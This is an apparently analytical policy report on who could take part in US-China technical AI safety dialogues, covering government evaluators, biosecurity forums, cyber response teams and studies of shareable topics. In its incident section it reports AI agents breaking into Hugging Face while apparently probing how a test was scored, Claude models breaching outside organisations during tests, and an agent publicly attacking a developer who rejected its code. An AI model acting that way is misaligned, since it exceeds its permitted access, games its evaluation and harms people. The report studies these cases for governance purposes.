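Asia Society finds a gap in both countries between the testers, who have the expertise, and the decision-makers, who have the authority. The gap takes a different form in each country, which makes it hard to find counterparts.

In the United States, the largest group of government specialists in testing frontier models works at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

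CAISI's political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month gives security agencies the lead in testing models for dangerous cyber abilities, with CAISI helping. Some expertise is also outside CAISI. Since 2024 the Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in secret for information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

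China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where two of the Chinese delegates to the digital economy dialogue work. Several members test models, but the association itself does not. Its supporters include well-connected scientists such as Andrew Yao, who has signed several IDAIS statements.

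| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI, with security agencies for cyber risks and the nuclear laboratories for nuclear risks | Individual institutions, including some CnAISDA members |
| Controlling release | Companies decide, and government testing is voluntary | The internet regulator requires security assessments and registration |
| Leading the 2026 AI talks | The Treasury secretary | The vice-premier responsible for trade |

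China's internet regulator has a formal power over model releases that no American agency has, but it mainly regulates online content and data and does not specialise in frontier risks. China's Foreign Ministry can discuss principles abroad, but it relies on outside experts to assess the models and cannot give orders to the regulator or the security services. The US Treasury has the president's confidence but only a small AI staff.

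Suppose CAISI wanted to compare a cyber test with a Chinese partner. CnAISDA could introduce CAISI to a laboratory, but the laboratory could not commit the Chinese government to anything, and an official with that authority might be unable to judge the test. CAISI understands the test but cannot promise that American companies will act on the result. The choice of laboratory could also cause trouble. In 2025, the US government put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it.

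CAISI's participation may also be difficult for Beijing, because its published assessments of Chinese models sometimes become political. Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment needs access to the model, but Asia Society warns that Washington may interpret this as a request for American technology. Asia Society also reports that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety experts by mid-2026.

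A new agency with all these skills and powers would solve the problem, but creating one might take years. A government can also narrow the gap for a single meeting by sending a senior official with the people who run the tests. Asia Society expects technical bodies to talk to each other while security and diplomatic officials oversee them. It suggests watching whether China's delegation includes Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and advises the United Nations.

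The calls for more technical staff come from fewer independent sources than it seems. Triolo was a delegate to the digital economy dialogue, which asked for more technical experts, and Asia Society cites his work and lists him as an honorary fellow. He also made the case for technical staff to VOA. He may be right, but his view should be counted only once.

### The network of government evaluators

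Government evaluators from other countries already meet regularly. Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members run tests together. In a pilot in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean evaluators tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They learned that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making a model run more cheaply. A second exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information.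 Representatives of nine members took part, and the published list does not include the United States.

The pilot showed that close allies can get different scores from the same model. In the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described, American and Chinese officials could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in safety, or for dishonesty. Someone who has run such tests would know to ask how the other side set theirs up.

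China is not a member of the network. Its rivalry with the United States probably matters more than its lack of a single testing agency, since Australia was a founding member but announced its own institute only in late 2025. China also prefers to work through the United Nations and its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which would be based in Shanghai. Singapore belongs to the network and also brings Chinese laboratories to its scientific exchange, so its evaluators could explain the network's methods to Chinese colleagues without waiting for the US and Chinese governments to appoint counterparts.

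## Reports from meetings of biosecurity and cybersecurity experts

Biosecurity experts rarely appear on the participant lists of the scientist-led dialogues, but they have had their own international forum on AI since 2024. Cybersecurity experts have cooperated across borders for much longer, through the teams that respond to cyberattacks. No standing forum is publicly known to bring them together with frontier AI developers from both China and the West, although one could be meeting in private.

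### The AIxBio Global Forum

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, founded the AIxBio Global Forum for AI developers, biosecurity experts, life scientists and policymakers. AIxBio is shorthand for the overlap between AI and biology. The first meeting took place online on 10 and 11 April 2024. According to NTI, more than 25 people took part, including representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and international institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. They discussed what the Forum should do and how it should work, and wanted to involve countries without advanced AI. One participant argued that such countries would have to pay for the benefits of AI, while "the risks will come for free".

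NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) compares several models for the Forum, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency with 193 member countries. An agency like that has credibility with governments, but it takes about two years to agree on a standard, which is too slow for AI. NTI chose to start with an independent body and small working groups. NTI also noted that AI, unlike aviation, is not a clearly defined industry, so it is hard to say who can represent AI companies. A Google DeepMind employee, for instance, may know little about the concerns of a start-up that trains models on protein data. Another difficulty is that developers may treat the details of their safeguards as trade secrets.

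NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* names the 19 of the Forum's more than 25 members who wanted to make their participation public. Only one of them, Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, works for a frontier AI developer. Two belong to Chinese organisations: Brian Tse of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China and Singapore, and Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University's centre for biosafety research. Most of the others come from biosecurity and the life sciences. James Diggans, for example, works at Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA to order, so the Forum can ask him whether a proposed check on customers would be practical for a supplier.

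Teran, writing for NTI, reported that the two working groups first met online in the autumn of 2024 and included more than 50 experts in total. One group discussed safeguards for biodesign tools, AI models that design proteins and other biological parts. DNA suppliers can compare an order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, but an AI-designed molecule might do similar harm without resembling any of them. The group discussed a project to set standards for the data that tools record about each design. Suppliers could use this data to judge what a customer intends. The group also called for research on predicting harm from a protein's structure or function. These proposals need cooperation between tool developers and DNA suppliers.

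The other group discussed new technical developments, risk assessment and model testing. It wanted standard tests and more testing by third parties. One participant valued having specialists in DNA screening and laboratory automation there, because progress in those fields could greatly increase the risks from AI.

In 2025 the Forum issued a public warning, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, with 43 signatories. Four of them work at Chinese organisations: Tse, Zhang, Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi. Anjali Gopal of Anthropic is the only signatory listed at a frontier AI company. Three well-known AI scientists who signed, Yao, Zeng and Yoshua Bengio, had also signed statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

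### A working group for people who test models

In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI launched a group for Chinese, EU, British and US organisations that develop or run biological tests of AI models. It is closer to a technical dialogue than the rest of the Forum because specialists from rival countries are to work on the single technical question of when they can compare the results of two tests.

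Evaluators in Beijing and London could test the same model and get different scores because one set its reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max". Evaluators do not always report this setting, according to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026). They may also have given the model different tools or compared it with different baselines. Full reporting would reveal these differences, but even evaluators who report everything may use questions that measure different abilities.

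NTI separates three kinds of study that people easily confuse. A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs certain tasks. A safeguard evaluation checks whether the controls on a model stop it from giving harmful help. An uplift study compares what people can do with and without the model. None measures biological risk directly. To estimate that risk, evaluators also need to specify the attacker, how they would use the model and which obstacle it would remove.

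The group plans a shared vocabulary, a standard form for reporting results and an exercise in interpreting them. Participants will all receive the same finding and decide what it means for a model's safeguards or release. They will then work out whether they disagree about the evidence, the likely attacker or the amount of risk to accept. Peter Haas thought that experts need a shared standard of validity to influence governments, and the exercise could show whether evaluators from rival countries have one.

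Participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only in general terms. This rule probably makes it easier for American and Chinese organisations to send people. It also recreates the hidden-profile problem, since an evaluator who knows from unpublished trials that a published test is flawed isn't allowed to share those results. NTI does not publish its member list, so outsiders can't tell whether any frontier AI company takes part.

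### Talks on military AI that turned to biology

Another group with Chinese members discussed military AI before taking up biology. INHR, an organisation with offices in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run this dialogue for retired generals, diplomats, technical experts and business people from 13 countries. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology, partly in Thailand. The place, month and change of subject all match those of the Track 2 group in which the retired general Jack Shanahan took part, so the two are very probably the same.

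During 2025 the group met biology specialists at a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva and at AI conferences in Geneva and Shanghai, according to INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). The 14 organisations that endorsed the resulting 20 recommendations include the Tianjin centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and St Petersburg State University. None of the 14 is a frontier AI company. CNAS experts helped draft the recommendations, but CNAS does not give institutional endorsements.

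INHR recommends that each government name an official technical contact for questions about AI and biology from other governments. It also warns testers not to confirm a model's design in a laboratory if that could create something dangerous, a warning that retired generals would have been less likely to think of without help from biologists. It suggests that testers work with companies on safe substitute experiments.

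The INHR group and the NTI Forum overlap, so they are not independent signs of Chinese interest. Five of the 14 endorsing organisations, including Concordia AI and the Tianjin centre, also have someone on the Forum's list of named members. Founders Pledge, a charity that has also written in favour of funding such talks, paid for the INHR dialogue.

### Paris and Washington

On 11 February 2025 NTI and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held a workshop at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The participants were about 25 staff of government AI safety institutes, model developers and biosecurity experts. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, they answered questionnaires beforehand and discussed risk thresholds, research priorities and ways to cooperate at the workshop.

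The participants preferred measurable warning signs to broad scenarios. They supported "if-then" rules, under which a developer who finds a specified ability in a model must take a measure agreed in advance. Such a rule can work even when nobody can calculate the probability of an outbreak. In NTI's account, participants also wanted technical experts to agree on which abilities would be unacceptable and then win political support for those limits. They proposed eight actions, including creating safe testing environments and forming flexible coalitions of countries willing to act first.

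Chinese experts probably did not attend. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as coming from "advanced industrial economies", a phrase that seldom includes China. Neither RAND nor NTI mentions a Chinese participant, but neither published a full list of who attended.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington research group, held a larger roundtable there on 12 June 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. More than 50 experts from universities, industry and government took part, including staff from two congressional offices and officials of a national commission on biotechnology. They discussed how AI changes biological risk and how to reduce that risk despite the rivalry with China. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*,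 which FAS published in January 2026, mentions no Chinese participants, although several people at the meeting recommended unofficial talks between experts.

FAS drew five policy options from the discussion but did not ask the participants to endorse them. It suggested a fast government programme to measure uplift, more research funding, stronger screening of DNA orders, tiered access to risky AI abilities and better coordination within the US government. Because the meeting was in Washington, all five were meant mainly for American officials and companies.

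The table below compares the meetings by the people they brought together.

| Meeting | Participants | AI companies named | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIxBio Global Forum, first meeting, 2024 | More than 25 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Forum working groups, first meetings, 2024 | More than 50 in total | None, though "major AI companies" took part | Not stated |
| INHR-CNAS group on biology, 2024–25 | Not stated | None | Yes |
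| RAND-NTI workshop, Paris, 2025 | About 25 | None, though developers took part | None mentioned |
| FAS roundtable, Washington, 2025 | More than 50 | None, though industry took part | None mentioned |
| NTI-Concordia group of evaluators, 2026 | Not stated | None | Yes |

The organisers named both frontier AI companies and China only for the Forum's first meeting, which dealt with the Forum's own structure. The table therefore contains no confirmed case of Chinese biosecurity experts working on a technical problem with staff from a frontier AI company. This may have happened in the working groups without appearing in the published accounts.

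Nearly all of this information comes from the organisers, who rarely record failure. They need funders and future participants, so they have little reason to publish who refused to come or which sessions achieved nothing. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues report that participants found the RAND-NTI partnership valuable, and NTI reports that participants voiced support for the Forum. Both statements may well be true, but a disappointed participant would have had nowhere to say so. The organisers also describe proposals in much more detail than their effects. It is unclear, for example, whether any DNA supplier now uses the design data that the Forum's working group discussed in 2024.

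### Where biologists and AI developers see risk differently

Before NTI set up the Forum, its study *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* recommended such a forum and reported disagreement among experts in both fields about how much risk AI adds and which tools are the most dangerous. The later meetings show more clearly what the disagreement is about, although their organisers seldom say which profession a speaker came from.

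Much of the discussion concerns how well test scores show that a model is dangerous. Several participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable stressed that uplift is hard to measure because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can hardly write down. NTI takes a middle position in its plan for the evaluators' group. It holds that better scores on factual questions may mean little if attackers still lack materials or skill, but that a model's ability to help someone correct failed experiments is stronger evidence of danger.

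The two fields also work at different speeds. One participant in the FAS roundtable noted that research influencing policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. As an example of how quickly findings can become outdated, FAS cites studies by RAND and OpenAI, published in early 2024, that found at most a small uplift. In May 2025, Anthropic took extra precautions with a new model because of the model's improved knowledge of biological and other weapons. A biologist who relied on the earlier studies could underestimate the newer model. Its scores could also lead a developer to overestimate what an attacker would achieve with it.

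Some people worry most about chatbots, which could help more people attempt something dangerous. Others worry about biodesign tools, which could help skilled people make something worse than they could make today. The two concerns require different experts. Company safety researchers know how a chatbot refuses requests, but many biodesign tools come from university laboratories and may have no safety team.

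A workshop in March 2026 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, brought together participants from policy, the military, universities and industry. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop's panel on terrorism thought a usable biological weapon would probably remain beyond individuals and small groups, even with AI. The panel also thought that most terrorist organisations prefer attacks that are visible and easy to claim. The Forum, by contrast, warned in its 2025 statement that AI was likely to lower the barriers and might make it possible within a few years to design pathogens worse than those in nature.

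These positions partly concern different attackers. The Forum's most alarming scenario involves a sophisticated attacker, while the Livermore panel discussed small groups. Even at Livermore, a later panel on technological competition was more worried that AI could make dangerous work easier. An organiser who wants biologists and developers to agree on a threshold could therefore ask them to settle on an attacker first. Otherwise they may argue about test scores when they actually disagree about who would use the model.

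Vocabulary adds to the confusion. In biology, safety usually means preventing accidents and security means preventing theft or misuse. INHR's glossary extends both words to AI, so biosafety also covers a model's errors and biosecurity also covers protecting its weights from theft. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so an interpreter can easily turn a question about accidents into one about weapons.

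### Emergency response teams and China's Framework 2.0

Cooperation between computer emergency response teams is the closest thing to a standing international forum in cybersecurity. A national team collects reports of attacks, warns possible victims and helps stop the damage. It needs colleagues abroad because an attack on a bank in one country may come through hijacked computers in another, where only a local team can quickly reach the owners.

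Many of these teams belong to FIRST, a worldwide association, and those in the Asia-Pacific also have their own network, APCERT. China's national team, CNCERT, has long taken part in both. APCERT holds a yearly drill in which teams from different countries handle the same simulated incident, so they learn before a real one whether their contacts answer and understand each other's messages. The United Nations has also created a directory of official contacts for serious cyber incidents.

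These arrangements do not replace a dialogue on frontier AI, although the designers of an AI incident channel could learn a good deal from them. Their members know how to contain an attack and whom to call, but few have trained a frontier model or studied why one behaved unexpectedly. Companies such as Google and Microsoft take part in FIRST mainly through their security response teams.

Meetings on cybersecurity and AI policy are missing different groups. Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026) summarises a February 2026 panel with Denmark's technology ambassador, an executive of the messaging service Signal, an OECD economist and two civil society specialists. Nobody on the panel represented a frontier AI developer, a response team or a Chinese institution. The World Internet Conference programme includes security companies, but the list in Zeng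 and colleagues has no American developer.

Chinese cybersecurity institutions have an unusually central place in AI governance. CNCERT and the national committee for cybersecurity standards wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. The framework covers familiar problems such as data leaks and attacks on models, as well as loss of human control and the use of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Western organisers might not think to invite CNCERT, because they might expect a Chinese document of this kind to come from a university AI department or a biosecurity centre.

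CNCERT could also help narrow the gap between expertise and authority, because it works under China's internet regulator and its staff are closer to government decision-makers than most professors are. But writing a framework does not require much experience of testing frontier models, so a CNCERT official would still need a colleague from a Chinese laboratory. Its natural American counterparts are split between CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which deals with cyberattacks.

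### Which experts the 2026 incidents called for

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

For a week after the attack ended, nobody could give a reliable account of who had done it. Both companies have strong ties to the United States and could contact each other directly. If the victim had been a Chinese company, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from the computers of a leading American developer, with no explanation from Washington. An incident channel would have been useful then, but only if the person answering could reach people able to find out what had happened.

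The victim's incident responders can establish what the intruder reached and whether it is still there, but they usually cannot tell whether a person was directing it. The AI developer's engineers can, because they have records of what the agents did, and they can also shut the agents down. These two groups worked for different companies in the Hugging Face case, and in an international incident they would also answer to different governments.

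Evaluators can help explain why the agents acted as they did. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, investigated the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. The reason for an attack matters a great deal to a government deciding whether it has suffered an accident or a hostile act, and an independent evaluator is more credible about that reason than the company whose agents carried out the attack.

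Legal staff decide what anyone may say. A company's records can contain customers' data, trade secrets and evidence for a future lawsuit, so an engineer who knows the answer may not be free to send it abroad. Governments also need lawyers to say whether an intrusion that an AI agent carried out without anyone's orders counts as a crime, an accident or a breach of an international commitment. If lawyers first consider these questions during an incident, the warning will come late.

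Anthropic also had incidents, in which its models entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The earliest tests took place in April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months later. Paul Triolo suggests that governments require companies to report such incidents, but the reports would still depend on staff recognising them.

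Response teams may not recognise an AI incident if they are looking for an ordinary attack. Udbhav Tiwari of Signal told a panel in February 2026 about an AI agent that offered code to a software project. When the developer rejected the code, the agent wrote and promoted a blog post criticising him or her, apparently without anyone asking it to. The incident involved no hacker and no unpatched bug. A response team would need a model engineer to understand such a case.

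Reporting systems make the separation worse. Maria Paz Canales of Global Partners Digital, a civil society group, pointed out on the same panel that AI incidents and cybersecurity incidents are reported through disconnected systems even though the risks overlap. A hospital might report a break-in to its national response team while the developer of the AI agent involved reports the agent's misbehavior to an AI regulator. Unless somebody compares the two reports, neither body will know that they describe the same event.

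### Why cyber talks are harder, and whether biology is easier

American and Chinese engineers have good reason not to discuss newly discovered software flaws at international workshops. An unknown flaw in widely used software is useful to spies as well as to the people who want to repair it, so both governments have an interest in keeping some flaws secret. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and American security researchers worry that Chinese intelligence services may learn of them before a repair is ready. The US government has its own procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work.

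The two governments also accuse each other of carrying out attacks. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China responded by suspending an official working group on cybersecurity that was only about a year old. Such contacts can recover. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and set up a new dialogue. But another accusation could disrupt these contacts again, and an expert who attends may have to meet someone whose colleagues she suspects of attacking her employer.

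That suspicion is hard to dismiss because defensive cybersecurity work overlaps with intelligence. The agencies that know most about foreign attacks often carry out attacks themselves. Technical associations are also affected. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and Russian and Belarusian teams after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Anne Marie Engtoft, Denmark's technology ambassador, told the panel in 2026 that diplomats had spent more than ten years negotiating norms for cyberspace while attacks continued to increase.

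Asia Society's view that technical experts may find biological misuse easier to discuss than cybersecurity is reasonable. A pathogen can spread to the country that released it, and neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist makes one. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons altogether, whereas governments accept a good deal of cyber espionage as normal. Biosecurity experts from both countries already belong to the same forum.

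However, the Convention has no inspection system to settle suspicions. Buchanan and colleagues report that the Livermore participants thought Russia and North Korea probably had significant stocks of biological weapons, and were unsure about China. The participants also said that Chinese and Russian officials had spread false accusations about American biological programmes. Legitimate vaccine research can look much like weapons research from outside, so an innocent question about a laboratory may sound like an accusation. Some participants complained that China benefits from open American biological data while sharing little of its own. The argument over the origin of COVID-19 makes these subjects more sensitive.

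Cybersecurity also has practical advantages over biosecurity. Evaluators can build an isolated computer network, let a model attack it and see whether it gets in. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help to start an epidemic, so biologists have to infer the danger from harmless tasks. Software makers can often repair a flaw in days, but Livermore participants said that countermeasures such as vaccines have to reach people one at a time. Cybersecurity responders also have real incidents to learn from, while biosecurity experts have very few deliberate attacks to study.

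Biology is probably easier to start with than cybersecurity if participants discuss only misuse by terrorists and criminals and published testing methods. The NTI-Concordia group has set almost exactly these limits. Biology would lose most of this advantage if the talks moved on to state programmes or access to laboratories. Even within these limits, the group's first members may find it easy to meet but still take years to agree on what counts as a dangerous result.

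Starting an incident channel with biology would make little sense, because the AI incidents of 2026 happened on computer networks and the next one may cross a border before any dialogue on pathogens has built enough trust to help. Response teams could begin with a drill around an imaginary accident that neither government intended, which would be narrower than a discussion of offensive abilities. They already hold such drills for ordinary attacks, so the main change would be to include model engineers, evaluators and lawyers.

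## Studies of what rival countries' experts can discuss

The topic of a dialogue largely determines who can attend, especially among company engineers, who know the models best and work under the tightest secrecy. An engineer at a frontier company might get permission to discuss how to report an incident, but hardly any employer would let her explain how it is training its next model. If an organiser chooses training methods as the topic, company engineers probably won't attend.

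Three studies consider which topics rivals could discuss. None is based on observing a dialogue or asking companies what they would let their staff talk about. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, was a main author of two and advised on the third, so agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

### An early framework for leaks

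In May 2024 IAPS described two ways a dialogue could help a rival. One is capability diffusion, the spread of know-how, which IAPS calls proliferation. The other is unintended disclosure of capabilities, in which a rival learns how capable a country's systems are when that country's government did not want it to know. An engineer who explains how to train a model to find software flaws contributes to diffusion. If she mentions only that her employer's unreleased model found 500 flaws last week, she discloses what the model can do without teaching anyone how to build it.

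Sharing knowledge about safety can also spread capabilities. In a common training method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely and the model more useful, so a rival who learned a better version of the method could use it to make its own models both safer and more useful.

Disclosure is hard to prevent because listeners can draw conclusions from remarks that contain no secrets. If an engineer mentions that her company has started testing for a particular danger, listeners may infer that its newest model could pose that danger. They may infer the same from a sudden tightening of safeguards, or from a participant who keeps bringing up biological weapons. They could also be wrong and overestimate what the other side's models can do.

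Theorists disagree about whether such disclosures would speed up a race to build AI. IAPS cites one formal model in which more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. IAPS considers national security a firmer reason for caution, because a rival who knows that a country's AI systems are weak at some task can exploit the weakness.

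IAPS recommends topics that people can discuss using only public information, such as how companies have carried out outside audits, what each country has learned from regulating AI, and what should count as crossing a red line. Among technical subjects, it prefers research that makes systems safer without making them much more useful. One example is anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour by an AI system. Another is work on how systems from different developers interact, which no developer can study fully on its own.

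IAPS based these recommendations on published research and conversations with specialists, and did not test them on real meetings. It left out the risk that spies would target participants, and did not say how much leakage a gain in safety would justify. IAPS also rated tests of whether a model can evade human oversight as safer to share than tests of biological or cyber abilities, because a rival could hardly use an uncontrollable model as a weapon. But it conceded that the same methods might help people build better agents. That rating has become harder to defend since the Hugging Face break-in, because the skills that let an agent escape control now look much closer to the skills it would need for an attack.

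### Four areas of technical cooperation

Ben Bucknall and 21 co-authors examined the technical work in more detail in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* For each area, they asked whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than one's own country, expose other secrets (such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure), or give someone an opportunity for sabotage.

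"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" judges verification and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. A method for checking that number does not make anyone's model more capable. The paper compares verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knows in advance how much the visitors can see.

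Verification still carries risks. An inspector in a data centre may notice what security equipment it has, and a partner who helps design a checking device could build in a hidden way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Some designs also need detailed knowledge of existing chips, so verification is easy to discuss in general terms but harder once chip engineers have to take part.

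Shared protocols reveal little because they mostly record what both sides already know. They include standards for protecting model weights, which a group can discuss without describing any company's own defences. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own products.

Sharing infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for other purposes. A computing cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Sharing software for running tests gives away much less, and the British and Singaporean evaluators have already let other countries use theirs.

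Evaluations can require testers to get the best possible performance out of a model on a dangerous task, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own model. The authors don't rule out cooperation on evaluations. They consider tests for false or biased content much less sensitive than tests of cyberattack skills.

They also distinguish collaboration, in which people work together, from coordination, in which they pursue the same goal separately. American and Chinese laboratories could each run the same published test on their own models and exchange only the scores. Neither would have to give the other access to its systems, though each would have to trust the scores the other reported.

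The ranking is the authors' judgement. They give no numerical scores and did not assess how much each kind of cooperation would reduce risk, so a topic they rank as low-risk might also be of little use. They list affiliations with universities, think tanks and non-profits, but none with an AI company or a Chinese institution. Engineers might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere, and Chinese researchers might have worried more about what American partners would learn.

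In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were easy to share because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Many AI safeguards are harder to separate from the model they protect because developers train them into it.

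### What co-authorship shows

Bucknall and colleagues counted co-authored papers and found that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain. They left out 2023 and 2024, the years in which governments came to treat frontier AI as a security matter, because the records were incomplete.

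The data show that researchers in rival countries have been willing to work together, but not that their papers made any AI system safer or that the same people could agree on a test or an incident threshold. Published papers also cover only subjects that researchers were free to write about, so the figures are a better guide to which academics might accept an invitation than to whether company engineers could accept one.

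Successful cooperation can also spread capabilities. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998. In 2015, a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. Researchers around the world benefited, including Microsoft's competitors. A supporter of open science would see this as a triumph, but a security official might worry about the spread of capabilities.

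### Common ground in policy documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, a paper led by Siddiqui and Lujain Ibrahim, looks for topics on which the two countries already agree. The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. The sample included national policies, company white papers and the technical papers companies publish with new models. The researchers mostly used documents from 2023 onwards, and they left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its domestic audience.

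Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and picked out 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They labelled each with the risk or governance approach it discussed, using a scheme adapted from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI policies. Two authors then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and discussed any differences until they reached consensus. They did not calculate a formal measure of how consistently different people applied the labels, so readers can't tell how much another team's results might differ.

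| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; attacks by testers to find weaknesses |
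| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

Even where the overlap is moderate, the two countries can differ greatly. For example, both wanted evaluations of what models know about dangerous chemicals. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state think tank, listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American government asked about uplift, meaning how much more a model would help someone make a weapon than the internet already does. Two evaluators could agree that chemical tests are important, then discover that one was testing whether a model refuses to answer while the other was measuring uplift.

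The sample is also seriously unbalanced. Government bodies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages and companies only 22, while Chinese companies supplied 115. Some of the material from both countries is now out of date. The authors relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. In early 2024 they found only some concern in China about models escaping human control, but China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 covers that risk explicitly.

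*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) also found similar worries in both countries, including about systems that escape control. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for public statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to sample opinion systematically, so their collection shows that some influential people in each country share these concerns, but not how many.

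Siddiqui and colleagues want governments to discuss tests of security-related capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors. Standards bodies would deal with reliability and other questions of commercial product safety, and an industry coalition on tracing the origin of digital content could work with Chinese companies on watermarks. Companies already send engineers to standards bodies, so these are the easiest subjects to involve them in, but also some of the furthest from catastrophic risk. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that common ground does not show where a dialogue would be most valuable.

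### What an engineer could say about three topics

The table below applies this research to an engineer at a frontier AI company. Its entries are inferences, since none of the researchers asked companies about their rules.

| Topic | What she could share | What her employer would withhold | What the other side would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Published test designs, common errors and which settings to report | The best ways to bring out dangerous abilities; results for unreleased models | How to make tests comparable, and possibly how to get more out of its own models |
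| Incident definitions | Which facts a company can establish quickly; lessons from public cases | Undisclosed incidents, customers' data and unrepaired flaws | What a warning would mean, and possibly what the company cannot detect |
| Training methods | Published research and general safety principles | Data, reward design, the scale of training and failed experiments | How to build a better model, or which expensive mistakes to avoid |

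Useful advice about evaluation methods can easily turn into a product improvement. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" gave much better results on many tasks. Evaluators use this technique to see a model's full ability, but Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have also built it into the standing instructions of some models. An engineer could safely explain why a model's score is meaningless if the test questions were in its training data, but her employer would be much more worried if she explained how she got a new model to complete a cyberattack it had failed the day before.

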